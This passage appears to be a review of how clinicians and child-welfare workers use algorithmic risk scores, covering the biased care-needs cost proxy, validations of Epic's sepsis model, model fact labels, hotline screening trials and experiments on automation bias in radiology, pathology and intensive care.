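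To anticipate the bias, a clinician needed to know that the score predicted spending and that hospitals spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Researchers had recognised this spending gap for at least two decades. She could hardly have discovered the bias from her own patients, because she would have had to compare many Black and White patients with the same score. The manufacturer knew what the score predicted, and a hospital could have asked before buying it. Measuring the size of the bias required scores and medical records for thousands of patients.

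A clinician who knew what the score predicted could have guessed that low past spending was keeping it down when a patient had five poorly controlled illnesses but a middling score. The programme gave doctors information from patients' records for this kind of review, but asked them only about patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within the same score bands would have given 26.9%. These figures don't show what doctors would have done if they had known what the score was designed to predict. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

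Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. Together they tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same scores, by 84%. The researchers note that other fields have similar problems with targets. Policing models, for example, predict recorded crime, which depends partly on where police look, and child-welfare scores may have the same problem.

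### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that calculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

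The result depends on what counts as sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted a hospital stay if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They also counted a stay with a diagnosis code for sepsis if the patient had two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ failure within six hours of one another. By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis.

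With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays, or 18% of the total. It missed 1,709 sepsis cases, giving it a sensitivity (the share of cases it caught) of 33%. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff had to examine about eight of them to find one case. The model caught only 183 sepsis cases that doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics.

Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis when it developed the model. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which departments and hospitals use differently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic had in effect trained the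 model to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised.

The original model's inputs also included antibiotics, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and ordered them could raise the score herself. An alert soon afterwards would partly reflect her own suspicion instead of confirming it. To avoid counting such alerts as successes, the Michigan team excluded scores calculated after a clinician had intervened.

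Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh himself said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently. But Michigan's test is more relevant to a hospital that wants an early warning, because such a hospital needs the model to find patients before staff do.

A clinician needed to know that the model's target was sepsis that staff had already recognised and billed for. She might have noticed at the bedside that alerts often arrived after she had ordered treatment. The number of cases the model missed would have been much harder to notice, because a missed case produces no alert and may be diagnosed days later on another ward. Epic knew how it had built the target, and a hospital's data team could have measured the effect by comparing scores with later diagnoses,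 as the Michigan researchers did.

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as a large set of decision trees trained at each hospital on Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ failure. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. They compared the versions using thresholds set for each health system so that the model caught 60% of cases.

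| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC at the four systems | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

Version 2 was better at every site, but between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged didn't develop sepsis. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case within the next 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60% of cases also varied, from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A doctor who moved from one to the other would have to relearn what a score of 30 meant.

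The 60% figure excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour without a blood count, because version 2 gives no reliable score in that hour until the count is available. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed would reduce the share caught there to about 42%. Clinicians can easily take this limit into account because they can see whether the blood count is back.

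The new target still depends on what clinicians do. Under the study's version of Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff take a culture and give antibiotics. Training and testing the model on this definition therefore can't show how it handles cases that nobody recognised or treated. The study didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another validation of version 2, reports an AUC of 0.86 when each hospital stay is judged as a whole, but 0.62 when every score is judged separately. At the level of individual scores, there were roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. The stay-level AUC measures how well the model ranks a hospital's patients over a whole stay, but a nurse who has just received an alert needs the score-level one.

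According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the model. Epic replied in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* that most of the reviewed studies covered its first-generation models.

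TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* describes a study of eight New York emergency departments in which Epic's separate model for children caught 36% of 189 sepsis cases, and only 3% of its alerts were correct. So a clinician has to know which model and version produced the score on her screen.

### The Model Facts label

In *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) proposed a one-page label to give clinicians this kind of information. The idea arose from a model the team had built to predict, on admission, whether a patient would die in hospital, so that doctors could discuss the goals of care early with high-risk patients. During planning, someone asked whether the model could also help decide who should go to intensive care. The team remembered the asthma case and realised that using the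 model this way might deprive patients of the treatment that explained their low scores.

The label resembles the information on a food or medicine packet. It lists:

- the model's name, version and the place where it is in use
- a summary of the model and how it calculates the score
- how well it performed in tests, including on local patients
- its intended uses and directions
- warnings and other information, with links to published studies

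The example label, for a sepsis model, warns clinicians not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, in intensive care without further evaluation, or in any setting where nobody has tested it. It also warns against assigning treatment automatically. Sendak and colleagues want hospitals to update the label as the model changes and write a new one when they bring a model to a new site.

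A label can alert readers to a blind spot only if someone has already found it or if the label states what the model predicts clearly enough for readers to work it out. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, which describes the model that predicts deaths in hospital, takes the second approach. Its fact sheet warns against using the score to prioritise patients for intensive care or to limit treatment, because patients may receive life-saving treatment during their stay. That warning covers patients with asthma, pregnant patients and other groups that nobody has identified. For the care-needs score, "predicts total medical cost next year" would have been a good start, but many doctors would also have needed an explanation of what that meant for Black patients.

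Sendak and colleagues didn't test whether the label changes decisions, and wrote that it still needed "rigorous testing and evaluation". Researchers have tested similar boxes for medicines in randomised trials, but those trials don't show how doctors respond to a label on a risk score. *Accelerating health system innovation* reports that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation makes these labels for its machine-learning projects, so hospitals can produce them, but this doesn't show that they improve care.

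Clinicians may also never read the label. Participants interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that people may ignore or misunderstand information that is hard to reach or badly presented, and that the information should preferably be part of the software. A convincing test would give some clinicians the label and the score and others only the score, then compare their decisions on patients for whom the model is wrong.

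### When tested accuracy is enough

Some philosophers think the demand to understand medical AI goes too far. London (2019) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors' knowledge of causes is often incomplete, and that proving a method works can matter more than explaining how. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew its mechanism. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, London adds that professionals routinely overestimate their own predictions and undervalue statistical ones, much as Meehl had complained. On this view, if opaque models are more accurate, insisting on readable ones could lead to avoidable deaths.

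The pneumonia project is the standard example of why accuracy on held-out records isn't enough. Its neural networks were the most accurate models, yet they might have sent asthma patients home. The comparison with aspirin suggests a tougher test. Researchers in a drug trial give patients the drug and see what happens to them, whereas the pneumonia researchers had tested forecasts on patients whose care the model had never influenced. A trial that used the model to decide admissions could have exposed the mistake, though some patients might have died as a result.

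London's position is strongest when the outcome doesn't depend on the decision. A mole, for example, is malignant or not whatever the doctor does next. If a classifier has matched biopsy results in patients like hers, she can rely on it for similar moles without knowing how it processes the pixels. But she still has to know what the test of the classifier measured and which patients it included to tell whether her own case is similar.

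When treatment affects the outcome, accuracy on past records can mislead, as it did with asthma. Users then need either a trial of decisions made with the model or enough knowledge of the data to predict where the model will fail. The developers of a rival sepsis tool from Johns Hopkins University say it has reduced deaths by nearly 20%, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026). If independent trials confirmed that figure, it would be better evidence for using the tool than any AUC.

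Even a good trial can hide harm to a small group. Suppose a model's admission decisions save 60 lives among pneumonia patients without asthma but cause 20 deaths among those with it. The trial would show a net 40 lives saved, and the hospital might adopt the model without noticing the deaths it caused. Someone who could read the model would have a chance to remove the asthma term first and keep most of the benefit. Using a readable model would have meant little or no loss of accuracy on the pneumonia data, since it did better than the other methods in the 2015 comparison.

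Readability would have helped much less with the other two models. A formula for predicting medical costs could be completely transparent and look sensible, giving higher scores to older patients and those with more past admissions, without showing that cost was a poor measure of need. The first Epic model was a form of logistic regression, one of the simpler types of model, and its main weakness was the definition of sepsis behind it. In both cases, a clinician could have learned more from a plain sentence about what the model was trained to predict than from its weights.

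How much the machine decides by itself also matters in this debate. In a 2025 review of the arguments, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. With the care-needs score, the hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile. For those between the 55th and the 97th, it asked a doctor, who could consult the records but may not have known that the score measured cost.

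## Child-welfare hotlines that use a risk score

Like the doctors who used the care-needs score, staff at child-protection hotlines can be unsure what their score measures. But they also have the call itself, which these scores largely leave out. A teacher, relative or police officer reports a concern about a child, and the staff must decide, often within minutes, whether to send an investigator to the family's home. US agencies receive about four million such reports a year and can't visit every family. If they skip a family that needs a visit, a child may go on being hurt, but a needless visit can be intrusive and traumatic.

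*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that child-welfare agencies in many US counties, including most major metropolitan areas, now use computerised risk tools. Some states have held back because of worries about bias, according to *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025).

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

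Researchers have paid most attention to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016. Its developers trained two models on reports the county recorded between April 2010 and July 2014. One estimated the chance that the county would remove a child from home, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. The inputs came from administrative records on everyone connected with the report and covered demographics, earlier child-welfare cases, public benefits, criminal and juvenile justice, and behavioural health.

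The software converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each point covering a twentieth of cases. It then displayed the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. If a girl scored 15 for a new report and 17 for removal, and her brother scored lower on both, the worker saw 17. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the software flagged the report as a "mandatory screen-in". Staff could still decide not to investigate, with a supervisor's approval.

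The 2016 version did not use the caller's allegation to calculate the score. A call from someone who saw a drunk mother drive her son to school would have produced the same score as a complaint about the same family's untidy kitchen.

The displayed number also did not show which outcome it predicted. A 17 could mean that the county was likely to take a child into care, or only that someone was likely to call again. The county later dropped the second outcome because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a report by its Department of Human Services. Like cost in the care-needs score, another call was convenient to record but a poor substitute for the outcome that mattered.

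Removal is a better prediction target, but it depends partly on what the agency does. The risk of removal is also a poor measure of how much a visit would help. A child at high risk may gain nothing from another investigation if an investigator came last month.

The tool has changed since 2016, so findings about one version may not apply to the next. Allegheny County introduced a second version in December 2018 with a different target, data sources and display, according to its *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019).

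### A fault that produced wrong scores

A technical fault in the first version created a natural experiment. Some of the software's queries of family records wrongly returned zero, so a family with six earlier reports might be scored as if it had none. Fogliato and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions workers had made up to December 2017. Most of the displayed scores were correct or close to it, but some were far off.

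| Displayed result | Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as mandatory | All flagged cases | 66% |
| Flagged as mandatory | Cases that should not have had a flag | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | All others | about 30% |

Workers investigated underestimated cases about twice as often as others with similar displayed scores, so they were not simply following the screen. They also seem to have chosen well, since investigators accepted more than half of the underestimated cases in the 11 to 15 band for services, compared with 15% of the others.

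The evidence about wrong flags is much weaker. In a 2022 extension, which counts each call once instead of counting each child, Fogliato and colleagues had only 41 wrongly flagged calls, so a gap of nine percentage points could easily be chance. After they adjusted for the month, the worker and the type of allegation, the pattern seemed to reverse. A wrong flag seemed to make an investigation more likely, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, but together they suggest some automation bias when a flag appeared.

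The workers were therefore better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. They may have feared missing a child in danger more than making a needless visit, and rejecting a flag was harder because it required a supervisor's approval.

The fault also did not affect cases at random. Workers investigated underestimated cases more often than correctly scored cases with the same true score, presumably because they saw signs of danger that the model would have missed even with the right data. Part of the apparent correction may therefore come from differences between the families.

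A worker who never looked at the score would also have produced much of this pattern by reading the files and listening to the caller. Some workers clearly did respond to the tool. Before it was introduced, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for a flag, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But for cases that did not qualify, the 2022 analysis found no overall change in how closely decisions followed the correct score, though the score may have had some influence near the top of the range. So for most calls, workers who appeared to be correcting the score may partly have been deciding as they always had.

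Either way, the workers were able to notice the error because they could open the county's data system and see the six earlier reports that the model had counted as zero. Many had also learned to read those records before the tool existed. Newer staff might be less able to read them, and the study can't show whether they would have noticed the error.

This makes the Allegheny fault a good test of whether people can resist faulty inputs, but a poor test of whether they can spot a flaw in a model's design. To catch a wrong zero, a worker needed a second source of information about the family but didn't need to know anything about the model. If the developers had instead chosen a poor target for the model to predict, the inputs would all have matched the records, and a worker rereading the file would have found nothing wrong.

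The tool displayed only the score, not its inputs. Fogliato and colleagues think a list of inputs might have exposed the wrong zeros. The list might also have looked so complete that workers stopped opening the original records and missed more dangerous cases.

### The racial gap in investigations

The 2022 analysis also examined whether workers widened or narrowed racial differences in the scores. The researchers calculated which cases the tool alone would have selected if it had picked the highest scores and kept the number of investigations the same.

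| Who decides | Calls involving a Black child | Other calls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| The tool alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

The workers responded to changes in the score in much the same way whatever the child's race, so they did not reduce the racial gap by following the score less for one group than for the other. They also considered things besides the score. The racial gap in their decisions was no smaller than before the tool was introduced.

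A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better. To show that, the researchers would need to know which children came to harm, including those in families that nobody visited, but they could observe services only for families that the county investigated.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines the same tool. Grimon and Mills report that an earlier version of this work found that racial disparities in the agency's interventions fell. This doesn't necessarily contradict the stable gap of nine points, because interventions can include steps after the first decision to investigate. Vaithianathan helped to develop the tool, so the independent analysis by Fogliato and colleagues is particularly useful.

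### What workers believed about the tool

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues later studied how Allegheny's workers used the tool, spending about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors (*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, 2022). The county had published detailed documents about the model online but told its own workers little, because managers feared that workers who knew how the model worked would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted.

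Most of the workers knew very little about how the tool worked, even after using it for years, and one asked the researcher to explain it. They made up their own ways to find out. Some guessed the score before running the tool, as a game. Others ran it with a relative left out of the report, then ran it again with the relative included and compared the scores. The table compares some of their beliefs with the model they were using.

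| What workers believed | How the model worked |
|---|---|
| Repeated reports raise the score | Correct |
| Younger alleged victims get higher scores | Largely correct |
| More people in a report mean a higher score | Correct for parents, alleged victims and alleged perpetrators, but a larger number of children lowered the score |
| Contact with public services, including welfare benefits, raises the score | Partly correct, but the model had stopped using benefit records in late 2018 |
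| The type of allegation has little or no effect (some workers) | The model had used broad categories of allegation since 2018 |

These guesses were good for people working largely from experience, but the mistakes could affect decisions. A supervisor who sees a score of 16 and knows that the family receives benefits might lower the score to allow for them. The model didn't count the benefits, so her adjustment is wrong and may lead her to dismiss a warning based on other records.

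Workers could also make good use of a correct belief. Several had seen parents in custody disputes report each other repeatedly. The model treats repeated reports as a sign of risk, so the score climbs even if neither parent is harming the child. To discount such a score sensibly, a worker needs to know that repeated reports raise it, or she can't tell whether the feud affected it. She also needs to know that the reports come from a feud, because otherwise she might wrongly discount the score of a child whom several teachers had reported independently.

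In another case, the workers overrode a high score that seemed to reflect the records of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. They also investigated a family with a low score because the caller had described worrying details about a visiting relative, whom the tool had not included. The overrides were reasonable but may not all have been right, and Kawakami and colleagues did not follow what happened to these children.

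Keeping the model secret didn't fully prevent manipulation. One worker, who thought the type of allegation affected the score, avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when entering them if this might raise the score unfairly. The secrecy also made workers distrust the tool. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs, and she couldn't tell from the screen whether this was a fault or had a good explanation.

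Workers who distrusted the score didn't always override it. They knew that an analytics team met monthly to discuss how often they overrode the flags, and some agreed with high scores against their own judgement. Overriding a flag also required a written explanation, which workers found tedious and thought nobody would use. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed her recommendation, but they then saw her switch to recommending an investigation because the score was high. She said she had to, although the score was too low to trigger a flag. Counting how often workers agreed with the tool would therefore have overstated how much they trusted it.

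Workers also disagreed with the county about what the tool should predict. They wanted to know whether a child was safe now, but the tool predicted removal within two years. The county meant this prediction to complement the workers' judgment of immediate safety. Some workers accepted this in principle but didn't know how to combine the two, and others thought long-term risk should play no part in the decision. One pointed out that contact with the agency was bound to increase the risk of removal, since only the agency could remove a child.

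### Reasons for disagreeing in Douglas County

Interviews depend on what workers remember and are willing to admit. Eiermann and colleagues instead analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports. The county was running a randomised trial of a new tool, so only some teams had a score.

The Douglas County tool used 460 facts from past child-welfare and public benefits records to predict whether a child would be removed from home within two years. It used neither the current report nor the parents' criminal records. Caseworkers had three hours of training, which explained that the tool used historical data and left out the current report. Some admitted they hadn't read the training materials.

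The teams reviewed the family's history and the new report and reached a view before looking at the score. If the score matched their view, they took it as confirmation and moved on. But both drew on the family's child-welfare history, so treating the match as independent support counted some of the same evidence twice.

Teams largely ignored scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker called them "useless". The researchers found no association between scores and decisions, and only two cases in which a score changed a team's mind. In the first, a score of 16 led a team to investigate possible physical abuse that it had planned not to investigate. In the second, a score of 20 made a team uneasy about an allegation of sexual abuse, and the team arranged for colleagues already reviewing the family to look into it.

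When a score surprised them, caseworkers usually explained it away by arguing that the tool gave too much weight to the past or to particular risks such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. Eiermann and colleagues describe this as rationalising a disagreement, so the caseworkers' reasons may not have been sound.

In one case, a caseworker pointed out that the score did not reflect a child's injury from a fight with their mother. The caseworker was right, and the injury was strong evidence for an investigation whatever the score. This comes close to a broken-leg cue, a rare but decisive fact that a model leaves out, although injuries are not rare in child-welfare work.

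Other explanations relied on a mistaken belief about how the tool worked. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal history to raise the score, but the tool didn't use criminal records. They had just read those records, so they could easily have assumed the tool used them too. Their training had covered which data went into the score, but apparently not everyone remembered.

The complaint that a score lacks context is harder to judge because it is true of every score, so it doesn't help identify which ones are wrong. The new report was missing from accepted and rejected scores alike, yet the researchers never saw a team question a score that matched the team's own judgment. To give a useful reason for doubting a score, a team must name a fact that the model lacks and explain why that fact makes this child safer or less safe than others with a similar history.

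One team's defence of its decision on a family with a score of 19 is borderline by that standard. The allegation was neglect, and a caseworker said the child wasn't malnourished, had soap to wash with and had eventually got home from school. These facts were specific, and the model didn't include them. But a child may have enough to eat and still be in danger, and nobody knows how much such details should lower the estimate for a family with that history.

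The teams' reluctance to change their minds is easier to defend than some of their explanations. They had the history and the new report, while the tool used only past records. A team that had weighed everything properly would have little reason to change its mind after seeing the score. But formulas usually weigh familiar evidence better than people do, so a surprising score is a good reason to recheck the history for something the team missed. The teams mostly speculated about the tool rather than rechecking the history.

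Researchers can use transcripts to check whether a reason is true of the tool, but they need to follow the children afterwards to learn whether acting on that reason protected them.

### A Colorado trial that followed children to hospital

Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial in a different Colorado county, using hospital records from across the state. Between November 2020 and March 2022, they randomly assigned households with a total of 4,681 children to have a score available or not. Teams of about five workers read out each new report, looked up the score if there was one, and then discussed what to do.

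The tool resembled Douglas County's. It predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years, mainly from the household's past contact with child protection, and did not use the current allegation. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance of removal, and a score of 15 meant a 14% chance. Workers knew what the tool predicted and what its inputs were, but got no explanation of individual scores.

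Their training also covered the tool's main blind spot, the content of the new allegation, with examples of cases in which the score should not settle the decision. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. A child with a long history may score highly, but workers should not investigate if the new allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

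Hospital admissions involving an injury were 21% lower among children whose teams had access to the score (about 0.13 per child, compared with 0.17). This result is uncertain on its own, because chance would produce a difference at least this large about 7 times in 100 if the tool had no effect (*p* = 0.068).

The researchers also built a harm index from injuries and five other kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, such as visits involving substance exposure. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). They had chosen the six components before the trial, but not how to combine them. All six fell, although none was significant at the 5% level by itself. The evidence for a benefit is encouraging but not overwhelming.

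More investigations don't explain these results, and neither does a focus on families with high scores, because decisions bore almost no relation to the score, as in Douglas County. But when teams had the score, the children they chose not to investigate suffered less harm later, and the share of investigated children found to have injuries rose from 6% to about 11%. The teams seem to have become better at telling which children were in danger, even though they weren't following the score. The lack of an association in the Douglas transcripts therefore doesn't prove that the score had no influence there.

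Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from piecing together a long, disorganised history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation and whether something in the family had changed. With the score, the teams' notes more often mentioned siblings or custody, or used words about time such as "new" and "prior", though the increases were only about four percentage points. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases, including those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

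On this account, the score prompted the workers to think about what it left out. They may also have considered whether a visit would help, which differs from how much risk a child faces. About 30% of children with the highest score had already had an investigation within the past year, so another investigation might have added little.

The explanation fits the data, but the trial didn't test it directly. The score may have helped by reminding teams to think about the family's history, whatever the number was. A trial could test this by giving some teams the score and others a written reminder to review the family's history.

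Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the tool alone had chosen which families to investigate. Their assumptions favoured the tool. For example, they assumed that no child would have been worse off if the tool had cancelled a visit that workers had made. Even so, under realistic assumptions about the effects of an investigation, workers with the score did slightly better than the tool alone, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that people and the tool complement each other, but this comparison by itself is also consistent with the two approaches being about equally good.

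The results on race are encouraging but involve few children. Without the score, workers were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children. With it, they investigated the two groups at similar rates. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23 children. Still, a low score could plausibly have this effect, because it gave workers a definite reason to doubt a first impression.

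The county took nearly the opposite approach to training from Allegheny's. It told workers what the inputs were, and at the end of the trial supervisors correctly recalled that the score summarised only a family's history. The designers had kept the inputs narrow so that workers would have information the score lacked. It is much easier to remember that the score covers the family's past and the worker has the information from the call than to remember a list of several hundred inputs. But the trial didn't test the value of this knowledge, because the same trained workers made decisions with and without the score. It measured what the score added for people who had already learned its main limitation.

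### A trial in Northampton County

A second trial suggests that a score can also help when people follow it more directly. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. For some decisions, chosen at random, supervisors received a risk score alongside the standard records.

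With the score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to enter foster care or receive services, and little changed for those at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial disparities widened. In the Colorado trial, by contrast, workers changed which families they investigated but did not favour those with high scores.

The difference may come from the kind of decision. A hotline team has just heard a new allegation and may have only minutes to decide whether anyone should visit. A ranking by long-term risk may better suit a supervisor choosing cases for closer scrutiny.

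Later reports are a less reliable measure of harm than injuries, because they depend on who sees the child and chooses to call. In the Colorado trial, harm recorded by hospitals fell, but new reports did not clearly drop. Foster care could also reduce reports about a child's parents because the child no longer lives with them. Linking Northampton County's cases to hospital records, as the Colorado trial did, would help show whether the children there were safer.

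## Doctors given wrong advice by medical AI

The hotline workers could check a score against a phone call that the model had not used. A radiologist who reads a scan with an AI usually sees the same image as the AI and may know little about the software beyond an accuracy figure. But she has years of practice reading scans, and she may have taken a general course on AI. Researchers have tested how well doctors with either kind of preparation cope when the AI's advice is wrong.

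### Experience at reading images

The usual benchmark is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), which Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but the researchers had made up. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust the product, and made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

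| Radiologists | Right answers when the suggestion was right | Right answers when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Less experienced radiologists did almost as well as experienced ones when the suggestions were right, but much worse when they were wrong. Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. The table doesn't compare these results with unaided reading, so part of each drop in accuracy may reflect the help that correct suggestions gave.

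The experienced radiologists presumably resisted the wrong advice more often because they were surer of their own readings. Knowing the product's design could not have helped anyone, because the product did not exist. Researchers plant the errors in many trials of this kind, so the trials are better for testing whether doctors resist bad advice than whether knowing a machine's design helps them.

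Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Part of the problem therefore seems to be how doctors take advice when they are unsure, which learning about software would not change.

An AI can also mislead by leaving something out. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. Because the study compared aided with unaided reading, the drop in those cases can be attributed to the AI. But the study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. In principle, a reader who knew what kind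 of cancer the AI tended to miss could have searched for it.

Two other sources suggest that training in the task helps. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents at two levels of training, found that training level had a strong protective effect (odds ratio 0.09), though the paper calls for larger studies to confirm this. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when the output is harder to check.

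### Pathologists and a real model's mistakes

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used advice from a working model, including its real mistakes. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the model's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure.

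In 38 of the 560 aided assessments, or 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI was wrong after seeing its incorrect advice. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), an earlier report of the experiment, reports 29 assessments in which the AI led an expert to correct a mistake. On this measure the aid did slightly more harm than good, although the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with it. Both can be true because a small shift near 25% can change the verdict, while a large improvement elsewhere may not.

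Researchers measure how far advice moves a numerical estimate with this formula:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist's first estimate is 20%, the model's is 34%, and she settles on 27%. She has moved 7 of the 14 points toward the model's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.5, and has crossed the 25% threshold. In Rosbach and colleagues' statistical analysis, the model's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate. Weighting two estimates equally is sensible when they are independent and about equally accurate, so an expert can be led to a wrong verdict without being especially gullible.

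The 7% figure looks much milder than the mammography results partly because its denominator includes consultations in which the model was right. Suppose the model was on the wrong side of 25% in 112 assessments, and the experts had first been right in 90 of them. The 38 reversals would then mean that experts gave up a right answer in 42% of the cases where they could have. However, the experts did not repeat the task without the AI, so some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency between two estimates made weeks apart.

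Time pressure did not increase the number of these reversals, but experts relied more on the model when time was short, and their errors in these cases were larger. Experts with more professional experience, or more confidence in their unaided estimates, relied on the model less.

The developers had trained the model on one collection of breast cancer images, but the study also used images from another breast cancer collection and a colorectal one. The model was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, which Rosbach and colleagues attribute to differences between the collections. A pathologist who knew that the model was trained only on breast tissue could have given its estimates less weight for bowel tissue. The experiment varied only the presence of the AI and the time limit, so it did not test whether knowing this would have helped.

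### Dangerous doses in intensive care

Doctors resisted wrong advice much more firmly in an experiment described in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). Thirty-eight intensive care physicians each treated six simulated sepsis patients in a mock ward, with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the physicians first chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw the doses that a supposed AI recommended and could change their own. They also said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

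In two of the six scenarios, the researchers set the recommended doses far too high or too low. Physicians would have stopped 83% of these unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe recommendations, which also counts physicians who did not stop the doses but asked for a senior opinion.

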